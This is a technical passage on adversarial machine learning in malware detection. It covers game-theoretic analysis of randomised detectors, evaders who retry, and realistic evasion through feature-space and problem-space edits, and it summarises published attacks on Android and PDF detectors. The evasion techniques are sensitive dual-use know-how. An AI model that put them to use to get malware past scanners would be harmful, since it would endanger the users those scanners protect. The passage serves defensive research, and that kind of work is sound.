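Suppose a malware author has a large collection of malicious files and a tool that applies the same edit, either A or B, to all of them. The defender can run one of two detectors. The table gives the percentage of files that evade each detector after each edit.

| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Detector 2 | 60 | 0 |

If the defender runs detector 1, the evader's best response is B, which gets every file through. The defender's best response to B is detector 2, which stops every file. The evader's best response to detector 2 is A, which gets 60 per cent through, and the defender's best response to A is detector 1 again. In each of the four cells one player gains by switching, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

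(The defender could run both detectors and block whatever either of them flags, which would stop every file in this table. But that would also combine their false alarms, and the example assumes that the defender can't afford this.)

A defender who must choose one detector and stay with it should choose detector 2, which concedes 60 per cent at worst, whereas detector 1 can concede everything. Randomising does better. If the defender runs detector 1 with probability p, edit A gets a share 0.6(1 − p) of the files through and edit B gets a share p. These are equal when

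0.6(1 − p) = p, so p = 0.6/1.6 = 0.375

Either edit then gets 37.5 per cent of the files through on average. The evader's probabilities can be found in the same way. If the evader uses A with probability q, detector 1 lets through a fraction 1 − q of the files and detector 2 lets through 0.6q. Both fractions equal 0.375 when q = 0.625. Neither player can gain by deviating, so these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium. The game value is 37.5 per cent, which is 22.5 percentage points better for the defender than the best fixed detector.

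Such cycles are common. Dritsoula and colleagues remark that most interesting instances of their game have no pure equilibrium, because an evader who knows the detector's choice can avoid detection completely, and a detector who knows the evader's choice can be sure of catching it. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that their game between a classifier and an adversary has no Nash equilibrium when both are deterministic.

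Games outside file scanning can also lack a pure equilibrium. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, give an example in which a defender has one perfect sensor and an intruder has two routes to two targets. Each undetected route the intruder uses gives it a payoff of 3 and the defender −1, while each detected one gives the intruder −1 and the defender 1. Wherever the sensor is, the intruder prefers to use only the other route, and the defender then wants to move the sensor there. In a mixed equilibrium of this game, only the defender randomises. If it places the sensor on each route with probability ½, each route gives the intruder an expected payoff of ½ · 3 − ½ · 1 = 1, so the intruder always uses both. Its total expected payoff is 2, compared with 3 if it could see where the sensor was.

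### Three existence theorems

Nash's theorem states that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Each player's set of mixed strategies is convex and its expected payoff is linear in its own strategy, so its best responses to any strategies of the other players form a convex set. Kakutani's generalisation of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a point where every player is playing a best response. Dritsoula and colleagues and Lin and colleagues rely on this result.

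Nash's theorem for finite games applies to trained detectors under 0–1 loss, which counts only whether each verdict is wrong, even though a detector's weights can take infinitely many values. Suppose there are 1,000 malicious files with two possible edits each and 1,000 benign programs. The defender's loss depends only on the detector's verdicts on the 3,000 resulting feature vectors, and there are at most 2^3,000 patterns of verdicts. Detectors with the same pattern are equivalent strategies, so the game is finite and has an exact mixed equilibrium, whether the detectors are linear models, decision trees or neural networks.

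The defender needs to mix at most 2,002 detectors at equilibrium. A mixture's performance depends only on 2,001 averages, which are the chance of missing each of the 2,000 malicious vectors and the overall false alarm rate. By Carathéodory's theorem on convex sets, the defender can reproduce any such list of averages using at most one more detector than there are averages.

The argument requires the reachable sets to be finite. Binary features guarantee this, but features that record counts or sizes do not. A game with a countably infinite set of choices may have no equilibrium. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins, every choice loses to a larger one. Randomising doesn't help, because any distribution over whole numbers almost always loses to a large enough number. In practice, a limit on file size makes the reachable sets finite.

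Detectors train on smoother losses than the 0–1 loss. Suppose the loss is convex in the weights w, as it is for a linear detector with logistic loss, and that w lies in a closed, bounded and convex set. Let qᵢ(e) be the probability that the evader applies edit e to file i. The expected loss is

L(w, q) = Σᵢ Σₑ qᵢ(e) ℓ(w, φ(e(zᵢ)), 1) + Σⱼ ℓ(w, φ(bⱼ), 0)

This is convex in w and linear in q. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved for finite games and Sion later extended, then gives

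min over w of max over q of L(w, q) = max over q of min over w of L(w, q)

On the left-hand side, w is a single detector. For a fixed w, one edit per file attains the maximum over q, so this side is ordinary robust training, in which the defender minimises the loss on the worst edit of every file. The detector that solves this problem is an equilibrium strategy. The defender has no reason to randomise, because replacing a random draw of weights with their average never increases a convex loss. The features can be discrete because the argument needs convexity only in the weights and the probabilities.

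The evader, however, generally has to randomise. Suppose edit A produces the feature vector (1, 0), edit B produces (0, 1), and false alarms limit the defender to weights of the form (w, −w) with w between −1 and 1. With the squared loss (1 − score)², the defender loses (1 − w)² against edit A and (1 + w)² against edit B. The robust detector is w = 0, which has a loss of 1 against either edit. If the evader always used A, the defender would move to w = 1 and reduce the loss to 0. If the evader chooses each edit with probability 1/2, the average loss is 1 + w², which is smallest at w = 0, so the defender keeps w = 0.

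This example also shows a weakness of the convex result. The robustly trained detector is optimal for the loss it trained on, which may not be the loss the defender cares about. Here the equilibrium detector gives both files a score of 0, so if it raises an alarm only above 0, both edits always get through. A defender who draws w = 1 or w = −1 at random catches half of them, but this mixture has a higher average squared loss, 2 compared with 1.

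The losses of neural networks are not convex in the weights, but Glicksberg's theorem (1952) guarantees a mixed equilibrium if both players' strategy sets are compact and their payoffs are continuous. A finite set of edits is compact, so are weights confined to a closed box, and the logistic loss of a network with continuous activation functions is continuous in its weights. The result can be derived from Nash's theorem, which gives an equilibrium whenever the defender is restricted to a finite grid of weights. As the grid becomes finer, some sequence of these equilibria converges to a pair of distributions, and continuity ensures that neither player can gain by deviating from the limit. Without convexity, the defender may also have to randomise, and the best single network need not be an equilibrium strategy. Glicksberg's theorem doesn't cover the 0–1 loss, which jumps when a score crosses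 the threshold, but an equilibrium still exists in that case because binary features allow only finitely many patterns of verdicts.

### Why one distribution per file is enough

In the formula for L(w, q), each file has its own distribution over edits. The evader could instead randomise over joint plans that fix an edit for every file at once. Because the total loss is a sum over files, two joint distributions have the same expected loss against every detector if they assign the same edit probabilities to each file. The evader therefore does no worse by drawing each file's edit independently.

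*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) splits the adversary's problem by data point in this way, and *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the attacker's strategy from the start as one distribution per sample. The defender's problem can't be split by file, because the same weights w appear in the terms for all files.

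Choosing edits file by file can also make the evader stronger. In the two-by-two example, the tool applied one edit to the whole collection. Suppose the evader can instead treat each file separately, and knows which 60 per cent of its files can pass detector 2 with edit A. A never works on the other 40 per cent, so the evader uses B on those. Against the defender's old mixture, the evader now gets through 62.5 per cent of the time with A on the first group and 37.5 per cent of the time with B on the second, an average of 52.5 per cent. The defender's best reply is to run each detector half the time, which lowers the average to 50 per cent. In the new equilibrium, the evader uses A on five in six files in the first group and B on all the rest. The game value rises from 37.5 to 50 per cent with the same edits and detectors.

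One distribution per file is enough only if the evader cares about the expected number of successes. Suppose instead that it wants at least one file to get through, as an intruder trying to enter a company's network might. If the defender draws one detector for the whole batch, an evader who uses A on every file gets nothing through when detector 1 is drawn, while one who uses A on half the files and B on the rest gets something through whichever detector is drawn. The outcome depends heavily on how the draws for different files are linked, which the probabilities for single files don't capture.

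### Meunier and colleagues' theorem for the 0–1 loss

Most work on randomised classifiers concerns images and other continuous data, where an adversary can move an input a small distance in any direction. Meunier and colleagues start with an example on a line. Half the data are labelled −1 and lie at 0. The other half are labelled +1 and lie at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The adversary can move any point by at most 1. The two classifiers are f₁(x) = −x − ½ and f₂(x) = x − ½, and each predicts +1 when its value is positive.

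Without an adversary, f₁ classifies the points at 0 and −1 correctly and misclassifies the points at 1, so its error rate, or risk, is ¼. An adversary can make it misclassify the rest by moving the points at 0 to −1, where f₁ predicts +1, and the points at −1 to 0, where it predicts −1. The adversarial risk of f₁ is therefore 1, and by symmetry so is that of f₂.

If the defender chooses between f₁ and f₂ with equal probability, the points with label +1 can still move to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. But a point at 0 has to move either to −1, which fools only f₁, or to 1, which fools only f₂. Half the data are always misclassified and the other half are misclassified half the time, so the adversarial risk is ¾. If the adversary always moved the points at 0 to 1, the defender could play f₁ every time and reduce the risk to ½. The adversary prevents this by choosing between the two directions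 with equal probability, and the two randomized strategies form a mixed equilibrium.

The value of ¾ applies only if f₁ and f₂ are the defender's only options. A classifier that always predicts −1 has an adversarial risk of ½, because it is wrong only on the half labeled +1. So the example shows that mixing two given classifiers can beat both, but a third classifier could do better than the mixture. In malware detection, a detector that ignores its input either flags every program or lets all malware through, so limits on false alarms and misses rule it out.

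The paper's Theorem 1 generalises the example to infinitely many classifiers and inputs. It makes two kinds of assumption:

- The inputs form a complete and separable metric space in which every closed ball is compact, and the set of classifier parameters is complete and separable too. Ordinary Euclidean space qualifies.
- The loss is measurable, lies between 0 and some fixed bound M, and is upper semi-continuous in the input. This means that it may jump up at a point but may not jump down there.

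The 0–1 loss of a neural network with continuous activation functions satisfies the second assumption if a score exactly at the threshold counts as an error. Under the theorem's assumptions, the lowest risk the defender can guarantee with a randomised classifier equals the highest risk the adversary can guarantee with a randomised attack, and an optimal attack exists.

The defender may have no exactly optimal strategy, so the corollary guarantees only an epsilon-equilibrium for every positive epsilon, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than epsilon by deviating. An exact equilibrium exists if there are finitely many classifiers, or if the parameters form a compact set and the loss is lower semi-continuous in them, meaning that it never jumps up at a point. The 0–1 loss generally isn't lower semi-continuous, because it jumps up when a change in the weights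 brings a score to the threshold.

Meunier and colleagues don't discuss binary features or program edits, so extending their theorem to them is an inference from its conditions. The set of vectors of m zeros and ones is finite, so under the Hamming distance (the number of positions in which two vectors differ) it is complete and separable, and all its balls are compact. Any function on it is continuous because distinct vectors are at least 1 apart. The 0–1 loss is bounded by 1. The theorem therefore covers an evader who may change up to a fixed number of features.

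Unlike a distance limit, a reachable set can allow a change in only one direction. For example, an evader that can add features but not remove them can go from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) but not back. However, Meunier and colleagues note that their theorem also holds for other compact sets of altered distributions. They describe the adversary's limits by a cost that is zero for permitted moves and infinite for the rest. For reachable sets, moving a malicious file to a vector in its reachable set has zero cost, and any other move, including any change to a benign program, has infinite cost. Each vector needs a tag for the file it came from, since two programs with the same features may permit different edits. With finitely many tagged vectors, the permitted distributions form a closed and bounded set in a finite-dimensional space. Such a set is compact, so the theorem's conditions appear to hold.

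When all features are binary, the theorem adds little, since counting verdict patterns already gives an exact equilibrium. It matters more for detectors that also read real-valued features, such as the randomness of a file's bytes, because these may allow infinitely many patterns.

### What randomised detectors gain

Against a single attempt, an equilibrium mixture of detectors does at least as well as the best fixed detector, but the gain may be small if one edit works well against every detector. Suppose we add a third edit, C, to the two-by-two game, and it gets 50 per cent of files through either detector. That rate is the same whatever the defender's probabilities, so randomising lowers the evasion rate by 10 percentage points instead of 22.5. If C gets 60 per cent through both detectors, always running detector 2 is as good as any mixture.

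Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, analysed a defender who runs one classifier with probability p and a second one otherwise. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which the two disagree. A targeted attacker learns one of the classifiers and finds an input that beats it, which also beats the other with probability 1 − Δ. An attack on the first classifier succeeds with probability 1 − Δ + pΔ, and one on the second with probability 1 − pΔ. The defender's best choice is p = ½, whatever the classifiers' accuracy, and the attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

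Two classifiers that each get 2 per cent of inputs wrong can disagree on at most 4 per cent, so if the defender picks between them with equal probability, a targeted attack succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. Vorobeychik and Li point out that more accurate classifiers therefore do worse under attack, though they don't recommend using inaccurate ones. In their experiments on email data, randomising between two classifiers trained on separate halves of the features made it harder for an attacker to learn the defender's policy. This advantage shrank with more training data, because the two classifiers became more alike.

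The 98 per cent figure may not hold for malware, because it relies on disagreement measured on ordinary inputs and an evader sends edited ones. Two detectors can agree on nearly all ordinary software and still disagree on every edited file, as the text detector and the import detector do on edits A and B in the opening example. The useful measure is how often detectors disagree on vectors in the reachable sets, which a defender can try to increase. *StratDef*, which switches among several malware detectors, chooses them partly to limit how many evasions work against more than one.

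Vorobeychik and Li found that a defender facing indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad class of inputs at once, should usually run the more accurate classifier every time. Randomising makes an attacker's information about the detector less useful, but this helps little if the attack barely depends on that information.

Other studies let the defender mix more than two classifiers. Dritsoula and colleagues allowed every possible classifier on a finite set of attack vectors. The attacker receives a reward R(v) for using attack vector v and a fixed penalty if detected, while the defender is penalized for false alarms. They proved that the defender loses nothing by using only threshold rules, which flag every vector whose reward is at least t. For ten binary features, this cuts the defender's options from 2^1,024 classifiers to 1,025.

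Suppose three attack vectors have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and detection reduces the attacker's payoff by 4. Normal users produce these vectors 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. One agent in nine is an attacker, and a false alarm reduces the defender's payoff by 1. In equilibrium, the defender flags nothing half the time, flags only the vector with reward 3 a quarter of the time, and flags those with rewards 2 and 3 a quarter of the time. The detection probabilities are then 0, ¼ and ½, so the attacker's expected payoff is 1 from each vector (for example, 3 − 4 · ½ = 1). The attacker chooses the three vectors with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The attacker uses the last two in the same two-to-one ratio as normal users do. In this model, the attacker always matches the normal proportions among vectors that the defender flags some of the time.

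In this model the attacker keeps its reward even if the defender detects the attack. Dritsoula and colleagues argue that this suits malicious apps that make money before an app store removes them, but not spam that a filter blocks before anyone reads it. A scanner that stops a file before it runs is more like the spam filter. The model also assumes a single type of attacker. Li and Vorobeychik's more flexible approach, in *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015), uses learning only to infer what attackers want. It then chooses randomised decisions by solving a linear programme that can include the defender's operational constraints.

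*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) adds randomisation to the games of Brückner and colleagues. Each player chooses the means and variances of normal distributions, from which the learner draws its weights and the attacker its feature vectors. An equilibrium exists if the expected costs are continuous and quasi-convex (roughly, without separate valleys) in these parameters. The players therefore randomise in a continuous feature space, where a draw from a normal distribution practically never consists only of zeros and ones.

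Rota Bulò and colleagues tested their method on 5,993 malicious and 5,951 benign PDF files, using 114 binary features that each marked the presence of a keyword. The simulated attacker could only add keywords. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the new classifier detected considerably more attacks than an ordinary support vector machine or the classifier from the non-random game, but slightly fewer malicious files when there was no attack. They attributed a similar result on spam to more even weights, which force the attacker to change more features. Since the attacker knew the weights it was attacking, the tests don't measure how much a hidden random draw would add. They left open how the robustness relates to the use of probability distributions.

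Experiments with images give mixed evidence on whether randomising over classifiers helps. Pinot and colleagues reported that a randomised classifier kept 55 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, against 42 per cent for a single network trained on attacked images. On the same benchmark, Meunier and colleagues found that mixtures of networks had an advantage of a little over one percentage point, but training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. In a simpler test with ten linear classifiers, their mixture beat the best single classifier only when the adversary's budget exceeded a certain size. These results do not carry over directly to malware, where an edit may change many features at once or none.

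### When the evader can try again

All these values are for an evader who gets one attempt. But a malware author can often submit a file, see whether it gets through, and submit it again. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that randomness can then make a defence less secure than a deterministic version of it.

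In the two-by-two example, suppose the defender uses the equilibrium probabilities and draws a new detector for each submission. Edit B gets through whenever the defender draws detector 1, which happens 37.5 per cent of the time. The probability that it gets through at least once in k submissions is 1 − 0.625^k.

| Submissions allowed | Equilibrium mixture, new draw each time | Always detector 2 |
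|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 60% |
| 2 | 60.9% | 60% |
| 3 | 75.6% | 60% |
| 5 | 90.5% | 60% |

The fixed detector gives the same verdict every time, so it never lets through more than the 60 per cent that pass with edit A, and the mixture loses its advantage over it at the second attempt.

A defender who expects retries can change the probabilities, but this doesn't help for long. With two submissions the best choice is to run detector 1 one time in six, which concedes 58.3 per cent, a gain of less than two points over detector 2 alone. With three submissions, no mixture beats detector 2. An evader who tries A twice and B once gets through a share of

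0.6 + 0.4p − 0.6p²(1 − p)

of the files when the defender runs detector 1 with probability p, and this is above 0.6 for every positive p.

If the defender draws a detector once and keeps it, the evader can't keep retrying until the defender draws one that misses the malware, but can still try both edits. With probability 0.375 the defender is running detector 1 and B gets everything through. Otherwise A gets 60 per cent through. On average, 0.375 + 0.625 · 0.6 = 75 per cent gets through, which is still worse for the defender than always running detector 2. If a company's five computers each draw their own detector, an intruder who sends edit B to all five gets into at least one with probability 90.5 per cent.

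The best reply to this objection is that failed attempts hurt the evader. A detected file may end up in a signature database, and the evader may lose the server or account it used. Suppose the evader gains 1 from a success and loses c from a detection. Another attempt with B then has an expected value of 0.375 − 0.625c, which is positive only if c is below 0.6. In this simple model the evader either keeps trying until it succeeds or never starts, since every attempt has the same expected value. If a single detection exposes the whole campaign, however, the evader gets only one attempt, and the one-shot value of 37.5 per cent applies.

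A defender can also make retries somewhat harder by deriving the random draw from a secret key and the file's feature vector. Resubmitting the same file, or changing bytes that the detector doesn't read, then gives the same verdict. The evader needs a new feature vector for each attempt, but if it can add thousands of harmless features, it will not run out of new vectors.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) removes the randomness from the defender's classifier. The defender fixes a set of random draws in advance and classifies every input by a majority vote among them. If the number of draws grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of edits available to the adversary, the vote's loss stays close to that of the randomised classifier with high probability. A handful of edits requires few draws, but the 2^22,661 vectors that adding API calls could produce in the example from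 Al-Dujaili and colleagues' feature set could require tens of thousands.

Even a "close" vote can do much worse than the random detector. A file that gets past 51 per cent of the draws gets past the vote every time, so the vote can let through up to about twice as many files as the random detector does in one attempt. In the two-by-two example, most draws are of detector 2, so the vote always matches detector 2 and lets through 60 per cent instead of 37.5, though that figure does not rise with repeated attempts. Lucas and colleagues recommend that defenders avoid randomness where possible if attackers know the model. They found that deterministic versions are easier to evaluate and that a truly robust defence is just as effective when made deterministic.

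Evaluations of randomised detectors should at least allow for repeated attempts. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) defines an attack's success rate over N submissions to the classifier. For a deterministic classifier, this is the same as submitting all N samples at once, so the measure allows a fair comparison between randomised and deterministic defences.

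Randomising is most useful against an evader who gets no feedback and can't tell which detector is running. Moving target defences regularly switch the models behind a detector to keep evaders in this position. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) evaluated several of these defences on malware and developed ways for an attacker who starts with minimal knowledge to work out how they operate.

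## Feature vectors that no working program produces

The games in the last section took the evader's list of edits as given. A defender rarely has that list and usually trains against changes to the feature vector instead. Some of the modelled vectors belong to no working malware, which tends to make the detector too cautious. The model also omits the vectors of some working malware, which can leave the detector with no protection.

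### From a vector back to a program

A search in feature space produces a vector that gets past the detector, but the evader still has to find a program with that vector. This is the inverse feature-mapping problem. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that many programs can share one vector and that many vectors have no program. Fooling an image classifier is easier. The features inside a neural network can't be turned back into an image either, but the attacker can follow the gradient to each pixel and change it. The feature map φ has no gradient to follow, since a program either imports a function or doesn't.

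Many binary features depend on one another. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied PDF detectors whose features are paths through a document's internal structure. A path can exist only if the shorter path leading to it exists. Four features that mark successive steps along a single path have 16 combinations of zeros and ones, but only 5 can occur in a document, because the path has to stop after 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps.

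Other features are linked by arithmetic. If a detector reads one flag for each imported API call and also the total number of imports, a program with 40 flags set can't have a total of 12. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested whether feature vectors generated by attacks on Windows malware detectors satisfied rules of this kind. None of the vectors from PGD, a standard gradient attack, did, and only 2 per cent of those from an unconstrained genetic search did.

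A vector can also satisfy every such rule and still belong to a harmless program. The exact solver that attacked the PDF detectors had this problem, since all its rebuilt documents had lost their exploit.

### What a real edit must satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on a real edit. Three came up earlier: the edited program has to preserve the original's behaviour, look plausible to an analyst and survive the defender's preprocessing. The fourth is that the evader can use only the available transformations, meaning changes that can be made automatically. For instance, an evader might be able to add code but not remove any.

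Each constraint removes edits from E(z), so it can only shrink the reachable set R(z). Robustness to preprocessing depends on the defender, because it requires that A(T(z)) = T(z), where T(z) is the edited program and A is the defender's cleaning step. If an evader adds permission requests that the app never uses, the app still works, but a tool that strips unused permissions restores the original feature vector. By adding such a tool, a defender can shrink R(z) without retraining the detector.

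Plausibility is the hardest to check by machine. Pierazzi and colleagues compared simple statistics of their evasive Android apps with those of benign apps. The vast majority fell within the range that covers 99.7 per cent of benign apps. They call this a qualitative check, and it involved no analysts.

### Side-effect features

Adding one feature to a program usually adds others. An API call needs valid arguments, and the code that prepares them may use other calls or classes that the detector also reads. Pierazzi and colleagues call these additions side-effect features. They write the modified program's feature vector as x + δ + η, where x is the original vector, δ is the change the evader wanted and η contains the side effects.

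Suppose a detector gives a weight of 1 to the exploit's flag, −3 to an import typical of harmless software, and 2.5 to a helper library that the import requires. In feature space, adding the import lowers the score from 1 to −2. The real program must also contain the library, so it scores 0.5 and sets off the alarm. If the library had a weight of −1 instead, the side effect would help the evader by lowering the score to −3. Side effects can also differ between programs, since a program that already contains the library gains only the import.

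In their attack on Android detectors, Pierazzi and colleagues borrowed pieces of code with features that the detector associated with harmless apps. They estimated the side effects of each piece in advance and discarded those that brought along so many suspicious features that they would have raised an app's malware score.

The DREBIN detector had caught 5,330 of the malicious test apps. Sec-SVM, a version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an evader has to change more features, had caught 4,108. The attack got every one of these apps past the detector that had caught it, except those on which the code-editing software crashed. Evading Sec-SVM took more feature changes, but the editing still took less than 100 seconds for most apps. One piece of borrowed code can switch on many features at once, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the evader's effort.

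### When the model allows too much

Let F(z) be the set of vectors that the defender's model allows for a malicious program z. The defender's strategy p is a single detector or a probability distribution over several. If the evader can use any vector in F(z), the defender's loss is

L_F(p) = Σᵢ max over x ∈ F(zᵢ) of E[ℓ(w, x, 1)] + Σⱼ E[ℓ(w, φ(bⱼ), 0)]

where E averages over the detectors w drawn from p. Replacing F(zᵢ) with R(zᵢ) gives L_R(p), the loss against real edits. The game values v(F) and v(R) are the smallest values of L_F and L_R over the same set of strategies. Let p_F be a strategy that attains v(F), which is what training against the model aims to find.

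Now suppose that the game is zero-sum and that F(zᵢ) contains R(zᵢ) for every file. The maximum over a set is never smaller than the maximum over part of it, so L_R(p) ≤ L_F(p) for every strategy p. For p_F this gives

L_R(p_F) ≤ L_F(p_F) = v(F)

The defender who trained against the model therefore loses at most v(F) against real edits. The defender's regret is the extra loss compared with the best strategy against real edits, which loses v(R). Subtracting v(R) from both sides gives

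L_R(p_F) − v(R) ≤ v(F) − v(R)

If training stops within ε of the best possible loss against F, both bounds rise by ε. That loss must be measured on the worst vector in F, which a heuristic search may miss.

The file with two edits shows that the bounds can't be improved in general. The game value is v(R) = ½ against the real edits, but v(F) = 1 if the model also allows the vector with both edits, which beats both detectors. Training against F then gives no reason to randomize between the detectors, because every strategy loses 1 against that vector, so it may return the text detector alone. Real malware with appended text always gets past that detector, so the loss is 1 and the regret is ½, which equal the two bounds.

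The guarantee is worthless if the model F allows too many feature vectors. If F(z) contains all 2^m binary vectors, the evader can copy the vector of any legitimate program. Any single detector then either flags every legitimate program or lets all the malware through, so v(F) is no better than the loss of a detector that ignores its input. F has to contain R but be small enough that some detector can do well against it.

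### When the model misses a real edit

If F leaves out even one vector in R, the argument fails at its first step. When the model leaves out appended text, the text detector's modelled loss is 0 but its real loss is 1, as with the search that never tried appending text. The training objective doesn't depend on the missing vector, so the loss there can be as large as the loss function permits.

A limit on how far an evader can move a feature vector can easily exclude changes that keep malware working and allow changes that break it. Tong and colleagues note that inserting many instructions that have no effect moves the vector a long way but leaves the malware working, whereas removing a single JavaScript tag can break it. One early Android attack allowed at most 20 changed features. Pierazzi and colleagues report that evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 on average, so that limit would exclude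 the resulting apps.

The same distinction limits one of their theorems, which states that a real evasion exists only if one exists under the feature-space constraints. This is true when those constraints follow from the constraints on real edits, because F then contains R. If a modeller adds a distance limit that real evaders don't face, finding no evasion within the limit doesn't rule out a real one. Their second theorem covers the reverse inclusion, where every vector in F corresponds to a working edit. Any evasion found in feature space is then also possible in practice. This condition holds for images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but seldom for programs.

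### Evaders who count their costs

In a general-sum game, the choice that maximises the evader's payoff may not be the one that hurts the defender most, so the bounds can fail even if F contains R. Suppose an evader has many malicious files and one real edit it can make to them. The edit costs 0.5, and the evader's payoff is the share of files that get through minus the cost. The model also lets the evader use, at no cost, a vector that no program produces.

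| | Cost | Get past detector 1 | Get past detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real edit | 0.5 | 90% | 60% |
| Vector without a program | 0 | 50% | 0% |

The defender must commit to one of two detectors, both of which catch every unedited file. Against detector 1, the modelled evader prefers the impossible vector, with a payoff of 0.5, to the real edit, with a payoff of 0.4, and the defender expects 50 per cent of files to get through. Against detector 2, the modelled evader prefers the real edit, with a payoff of 0.1 instead of 0, and 60 per cent get through. The defender therefore chooses detector 1. But the real evader can't produce the impossible vector, so it uses the real edit and gets 90 per cent of files through.

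v(F) is 0.5 and v(R) is 0.6, so F, the larger set, has the smaller value. The actual loss is 0.9, which is above v(F), and the regret is 0.3 even though v(F) − v(R) is negative. The modelled evader turns away from the more harmful edit because the impossible vector is available.

A defender can recover the first bound by training against the most harmful vector in F, whatever the evader would prefer, because the real evader's choice lies in F and can't do more damage. The same training doesn't recover the bound on regret, because an evader with costs may avoid its most harmful edits, and the best strategy against it may then lose less than v(R).

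### Four PDF detectors

Tong and colleagues tested how well training on feature vectors protects against real malicious documents. Their four detectors were all support vector machines with a non-linear kernel. SL2013 and Hidost both read structural paths, but Hidost merges paths with similar meanings and so has far fewer features. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which reads a document's metadata and content, such as its size and how often certain keywords occur. One version keeps the numbers, and the other records only whether each is zero.

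The training data contained 5,586 malicious and 4,476 benign files. The real attack was EvadeML, a genetic search that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a document, favours variants that the detector scores as more benign, and checks in a sandbox that they are still malicious. It needs no knowledge of the detector beyond its scores. Tong and colleagues measured robustness as the percentage of 100 malicious test documents for which EvadeML found no variant that evaded detection.

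They hardened each detector by retraining, a loop for which Li and Vorobeychik had proved a guarantee. At each round they attacked the current detector, added the evasive vectors to the training data with the label "malicious", and trained again. One set of detectors trained on EvadeML's variants of 40 documents that were not in the test set. Another trained on vectors from a feature-space model, in which the evader minimises

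f(x) + λ · c(x_M, x)

where f is the detector's score, x_M is the original malicious vector and c is the squared distance between the two vectors. For binary features c is the number of changes. In most of the experiments λ was 0.005, so 100 changed features cost as much as half a point of score. A local search changed one randomly chosen feature at a time and started again from several random points.

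| Detector | Features | Original | Retrained on feature vectors | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 binary | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost | 961 binary | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numbers | 135 real-valued | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| PDFRate, flags | 135 binary | 100 | 100 | not needed |

The feature-space model left a large gap for the two structure-based detectors. With 100 test documents, SL2013's 62 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about ten points, so chance doesn't explain the difference from 96 per cent. On PDFRate, the feature-space model did at least as well as the real attack, with a lead of four documents. An earlier study had put the original SL2013 at 0 per cent, but Tong and colleagues traced part of that result to a bug in how EvadeML extracted the features.

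The 38 per cent of documents that still evaded SL2013 do not contradict the bounds, because neither bound applies to this game. The modelled evader may reach any binary vector, so F contains R, but only the penalty λ stops it from copying a harmless document outright, and that penalty makes the game general-sum.

All the retrained detectors kept an area under the ROC curve (a measure of how well the scores separate malicious from benign files) of about 99 per cent or more. However, feature-space retraining lowered detection at the low false-alarm rates that antivirus products need. For Hidost, the share of malware caught dropped noticeably when the false-alarm rate had to stay below 1 per cent. Retraining on EvadeML caused almost no such drop.

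The flag version of PDFRate resisted EvadeML without retraining. This surprised the authors, who offer no explanation. Perhaps inserted material easily changes a count or a file size but less often changes whether a keyword occurs at all.

### Holding the exploit in place

Tong and colleagues then restricted the feature-space model. They defined a conserved feature as one that the evader can't change in isolation without destroying the malicious function. In SL2013, for example, the path to a script that runs when the document opens is conserved, because without it the exploit never starts.

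To find the conserved features, they deleted each object from a malicious document in turn and ran the result in a sandbox. If the document stopped behaving maliciously, the corresponding feature was a candidate. They then replaced the object with one from a benign document and kept the candidate only if this also stopped the malicious behaviour. They found 8 conserved features among SL2013's 6,087, 7 for Hidost and 4 for the version of PDFRate that uses binary features.

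Ordinary feature selection doesn't reliably find the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues limited a linear classifier to 8 of SL2013's features, it chose only 3 of the 8 conserved ones and had poor robustness. It included all 8 only when it used 510 features. Statistical selection favours features that separate past malware from past benign files, and some of these, such as a missing author name, reflect carelessness that a malware author can easily fix.

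In the restricted model, the evader minimises the same objective but can't change the conserved features. Robustness to EvadeML rose from 62 to 87 per cent on SL2013 and from 70 to 100 per cent on Hidost. Detection of ordinary malware also improved compared with the unrestricted model, particularly at low false alarm rates.

The likely reason is that retraining adds mislabeled vectors. An unrestricted search can lower a malicious document's score by removing the exploit. The resulting vector describes a harmless document but is labeled as malware in the training data. The detector then learns to flag harmless-looking documents and may never be trained on evasions that keep the exploit.

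Conserved features alone are not a sufficient detector. A classifier that used only the 8 from SL2013 resisted EvadeML completely, but it missed 11 per cent of ordinary malware at a false alarm rate of 4 per cent. A rule that flags JavaScript missed 14 per cent at the same false alarm rate.

The restriction can also cut real edits out of the model, because a feature that one document needs may be optional in another. Tong and colleagues had to use one list for all documents, and they dropped a feature only if it was optional in at least three times as many documents as needed it. A feature could thus stay on the list although most documents didn't need it, and for those documents the restricted F may no longer contain R. The effect of the choice of list is also hard to predict. A shorter list with only the JavaScript features gave 100 per cent on SL2013, better than the full list, but only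 53 per cent on Hidost.

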